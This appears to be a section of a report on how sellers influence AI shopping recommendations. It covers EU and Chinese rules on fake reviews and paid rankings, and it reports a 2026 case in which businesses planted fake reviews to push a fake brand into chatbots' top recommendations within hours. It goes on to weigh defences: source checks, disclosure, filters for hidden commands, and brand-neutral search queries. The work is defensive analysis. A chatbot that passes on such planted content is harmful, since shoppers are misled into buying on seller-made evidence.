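The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans fake reviews, paid articles that hide the payment, and sellers who pose as consumers. Since May 2022 it has also banned search services from hiding payments for a higher ranking. That ban does not cover sellers that improve their own pages, because they pay the search service nothing. The fee that Shopify pays to the company behind a shopping agent looks closer to what the ban covers, although a court might have to decide whether an agent's recommendation counts as a search result. National authorities, which enforce the directive, and the European Commission checked 223 websites for a 2022 report and could not confirm that 144 of them were doing enough to ensure that reviews were genuine.

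China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law bans false promotion and helping another company with it, and the ban on helping matters because agencies do much of this work. Separate internet advertising rules, in force since May 2023, require an advertising label on reviews and personal stories that promote a product and include a link to buy it. The issue became prominent on 15 March 2026, when the state broadcaster's annual consumer-rights programme exposed businesses that planted fake reviews online. According to Luo and Chen, these businesses could get a fake brand into the top recommendations of major Chinese chatbots within hours. They report that China's internet regulator has since included the practice in its 2026 enforcement campaign.

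A blogger can comply with disclosure laws by writing "paid partnership" at the top of a post, but a chatbot that draws on the post may repeat the praise and leave out the notice. Chatbot operators could fix this by detecting such notices and repeating them beside the recommendation. Detection should be fairly easy, since the notices have to be clear to human readers, but repeating the notices would give sellers another reason to omit them.

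### When every page is lawful

Suppose a search for moisturizers returns eight pages. Three are product pages, two are lists in which manufacturers rank their own cream first, and three are magazine articles that paraphrase one manufacturer's press release. Every page is accurate and names its publisher, so a fact-checker would find no errors and a regulator would have no case. If the writing is plain, a persuasion filter would flag little. But nobody independent has tested any of the creams, and the manufacturers that publish the most have the best chance of being recommended.

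Checking the sources addresses this problem more directly than stricter filtering, which would have to remove honest text. A system that grouped the magazine articles with the press release and discounted each manufacturer's ranking of itself would find no independent evidence in the eight pages. It could then search for laboratory tests or verified buyers' reviews and, if it found none, tell the shopper that all of its information came from the sellers. Supplying missing facts, such as prices and return terms, would also reduce the model's reliance on brand names.

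There is a case for putting source checks ahead of broader text filters, while keeping filters for hidden commands, keyword stuffing and fake endorsements. Disclosure takes less work than either, but it depends on shoppers reading the note and acting on it. They have little chance to do so if an AI agent makes the purchase. Source checks work only if somebody has tested the products independently. Such tests may not exist for a new company's product, and a rule requiring them would favour established brands.

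Source checks and disclosure cannot fully correct a preference already in the model's weights. When ChatGPT answers without a search, there are no retrieved pages to give less weight or publishers to disclose. When it does search, its queries may already include the brands the model tends to recommend, so an operator could require at least one query without brand names, which would be easy to test. Changing the preference itself requires training, for example on preference data in which no shop or brand has the better product more often than its rivals.
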